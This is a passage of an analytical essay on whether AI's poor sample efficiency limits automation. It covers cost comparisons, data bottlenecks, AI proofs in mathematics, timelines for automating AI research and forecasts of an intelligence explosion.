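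ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore don't contradict Patel's claim about training. They don't support it either, because a better training method could also produce a model that learns faster in use. Testing whether the method makes a difference would require training two models on the same data, one with an old method and one with a new method, then counting how many actions each needs in games that neither has seen. The models in ARC Prize's table differ in both method and data.

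## Whether inefficient learning limits what AI can do

A training method that needs far more data than a person can still be worth using, because a developer has to teach a model each skill only once. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines someone who has to read all the code in GitHub's public repositories to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, since the graduate could work on only one project at a time. But a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as customers want, which spreads the cost of training over billions of sessions.

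### The cost of each use

Suppose it costs C dollars to teach a model a skill and r dollars to run it each time, and the model does the task n times before its training goes out of date. The average cost is

C/n + r.

If a person does the task for w dollars, the model is cheaper once n exceeds C/(w − r).

In an invented example, training an accountant costs $50,000, and the accountant prepares 2,000 tax returns in a career, so each return costs $25 in training plus $300 in pay. Training a model to do the same work costs $50 million, a thousand times as much, but running it costs only $5 per return. The model becomes cheaper overall after 156,250 returns.

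| Kind of return | Returns before retraining | Model's cost per return | Accountant's cost per return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, and the rules stay the same | 10 million | $10 | $325 |
| Less common, and the rules last ten years | 1 million | $55 | $325 |
| The same, but the rules change every year | 100,000 | $505 | about $330 |
| Rare | 2,000 | $25,005 | $325 |

When the rules change every year, the accountant relearns them in a few days, which adds about $5 per return, while the developer pays for the whole training again. (A real developer could probably reuse some of the old training.) If a better method needed a tenth of the data and cut the training cost in proportion, the model would also be cheaper than the accountant in the third row, at $55 per return. It would still be more expensive for the rare returns, at $2,505. In this example, sample efficiency determines how much of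 the rarer and faster-changing work is worth automating, but common work is worth automating either way.

Knoche similarly argues in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) that models could automate jobs quickly even if they stayed 100 times less data-efficient than people forever. People would keep the work only where automation costs more than the wages it would save, and where the work changes too fast for models to learn it by training or from context.

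### Work that models can't practise

The calculation assumes that developers can pay to get the data. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most jobs the relevant data doesn't exist. There may be plenty of writing about a job, but few records of people doing it step by step. Reed compares training on such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games, and adds that greater sample efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data.

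That last point is too strong. Someone who starts an unfamiliar job also has no records of it, and gets data by trying things and seeing the results. A model that learned efficiently could learn the job this way in a few attempts, while an inefficient one might need thousands, which no customer would tolerate. Reed is right, though, that neither model could get this experience inside the data centre.

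Models also have difficulty practising tasks that developers can't easily repeat. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) uses this to explain why models were slower to learn to operate ordinary websites than to write code. A thousand agents can each attempt the same programming task in an identical copy of the software, but if they all practised on Amazon's real checkout page, Amazon would block them. Developers can build copies of websites, but that takes a lot of work. Robots have a similar problem because every attempt takes real time on a physical machine.

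A model that learned quickly enough in use might not need this practice. New employees often take six months to become useful, and a model might be able to keep that much work in its context, but this would take a lot of memory. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I've been thinking about this weekend* (2026), Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much as its weights use per token of training text. At the 2,000 words an hour that Patel assumes for people, six months of work (125 eight-hour days) would come to about 2.7 million tokens and fill more than 800 gigabytes. Newer models store context more compactly, but each job needs its own memory, so developers can't spread the cost over all their customers as they do with training.

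### Proving old conjectures

Recent results in mathematics show how capable AI can become despite poor sample efficiency. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, about a famous question on the equations of fluid flow that its AI had settled in 88 hours. According to Patel, AI has also produced hundreds of other important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had sought for decades.

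In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

If intelligence were only sample efficiency, a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis could count as less intelligent than a child who learned to talk from a few million words. This is a good reason not to use the definition alone to predict what a system can do. It doesn't refute the definition as a way to compare learners, because the proofs don't show how much data the models would have needed. The proofs also make it hard to dismiss the models as lookup tables, because no one had a proof for them to memorize.

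Mathematics is also the field where a shortage of data matters least. Given unlimited time, a short program could check every possible proof, starting with the shortest, until it found a proof of the conjecture. In the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, a proof contains almost no information beyond the axioms and the statement to be proved. It is hard to find because of the computation required, which neither sample efficiency nor Chollet's formula counts. A company can't work out what its customers will want next year by computation alone, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about work that depends on unknown facts.

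### Forecasts about unfamiliar work

In June 2026 Patel expected developers to automate common office tasks by training AI on them, but thought that jobs full of unfamiliar problems would be harder to automate. Patel counted software engineering among these jobs and offered to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI would make them more useful.

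By 13 November, Patel expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. The new forecast doesn't assume that models have become efficient learners. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says they are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace a video editor. Patel thinks models can become very good at AI research first, because a computer can check many of its results, as in mathematics, and can then help remove their other weaknesses.

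Other forecasters disagree about how soon this might happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature".

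### Whether better learning would need more computation

Byrnes thinks a far better learning algorithm remains to be found and would need very little hardware. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. He says he bases this mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and only partly on people's sample efficiency. He doesn't think the brain is just a huge language model, because the brain keeps learning throughout life, plans with a model of the world, and has circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers.

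Knoche expects that most of the remaining ways to learn more from each example, such as imagined practice, replaying experience and generating synthetic text, will use more computation. Knoche therefore thinks that training a human-level AI would take at least a thousand times as much computation as the best gaming chip can supply. Knoche also doesn't expect the brain's learning rule to help much, because it evolved to work with slow, noisy cells that can't coordinate their updates as a computer can.

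The disagreement matters for policy, because controls on large stocks of chips would do little if Byrnes is right. The experiments so far partly support Knoche, since the largest savings in data came from training many models for many passes. But some Slowrun entrants saved data with hardly any more computation, and the speedrun contestants probably saved both data and computation. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes saving both in another way, by training very large networks with such large, noisy updates that the networks memorise little and eventually settle on general solutions. None of this comes close to what Byrnes predicts.

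Knoche gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with a few known improvements and about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. The model would need over a thousand times as much memory as the computer in a Tesla has. If it worked, much of the human advantage in driving would turn out to come from size and preparation.

### Leaving the problem to AI researchers

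Developers hope to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers find a more efficient way of learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends this plan. Its scenario starts when a company's AIs alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. These AIs would still learn inefficiently, but would make up for it through their numbers, their speed and the huge amount of existing data about AI research. They would then improve AI software faster and faster with a nearly fixed stock of chips. Forethought expects this to produce, among other things, a way of learning at least as sample-efficient as a person's.

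After that, learning ordinary jobs might not take long. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from in each one. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, because their data protects them from competitors, but Forethought expects many to accept deals that give them exclusive use of the resulting model. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

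Forethought expects data problems to slow the process in two ways, the first of which it calls the "paradigm tax". Models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, there will be at most a few papers about it at first, which won't be enough for a learner that needs so many examples. AI might then match people on existing techniques but fall behind them on the ones it invents. Developers could generate a lot of varied text about each new technique, but this would take time and computation. The second delay comes once AI is better than human experts, because developers can no longer improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations.

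Forethought would be surprised if these delays more than doubled the length of the explosion. In its example, AI would take four months to become somewhat superhuman and one more month to become superintelligent. The delays might stretch these stages to 6 and 1.5 months, but progress would still accelerate. This assumes that both stages slow down by the same factor. The second might slow down more, since the newest techniques would build on others that the AIs also understood poorly. Still, it would have to slow down sixfold, not 1.5-fold, to take as long as the first.

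### From inefficient researcher to efficient algorithm

The plan's weakest point is that AIs that learn inefficiently would have to invent an efficient learning algorithm. Nothing makes this impossible. Evolution produced human learning through enormous trial and error, without understanding it. A search needs ideas to try, an easy way to test them and a score that shows which are better. The Slowrun contest already provides the test and the score. Patel suggests further tests, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

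AI is already speeding up research. Patel cites METR, an independent evaluator, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because Anthropic was using AI. Patel argues that AI research rewards persistence and combining known ideas, which models excel at, and that developers care more about whether a method works than why.

It is less clear whether such a search would find anything close to human efficiency. The best Slowrun entries are still far from it. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), by the news site Transformer, Reed predicts that automated researchers will be worse at inventing new paradigms than at other research. Forethought is itself unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency. Its forecast also relies on better in-context learning, synthetic data and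 the possibility of an entirely new approach.

Tests that use little computation can also mislead, as they did for training on cellular automata. An automated search would turn up many more false leads, and ruling them out could take large training runs. Forethought concedes that the explosion might not happen at all if new methods help only with ever more computation, though it classes this as a shortage of computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains depended on growing computation in this way.

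One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that researchers also need good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and have to keep updating it as the field changes. Because large experiments are rare, the reader argued, researchers have to learn this from a few examples, which the AIs would be bad at. Forethought replied that people would keep doing such work at first. It added that thousands of copies of an AI could later study and practise a new technique at once, and that no human would have years of experience with it either.

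Even a successful algorithm might not work as well outside the data centre. Forethought notes that AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, that transformers moved from text to images, and that people use brains shaped by hunting to study physics. But AlphaZero needed millions of games, and transformers usually need a lot of data in each new field, so these two examples show that a learning method can transfer, but not that its sample efficiency does. Only the human example shows both. EfficientZero V2's sample efficiency varied even among Atari games, some of which it learned very quickly and others hardly at all.

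Forethought proposes developing an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then testing how quickly it learns very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government computer systems. This would show whether the algorithm suits only the tasks its inventors used. Reed doubts that AI researchers could judge a general learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems, and notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark. A few trials in real workplaces would help researchers judge the algorithm, but some work takes years to show results, and even an efficient learner would have to wait for them.
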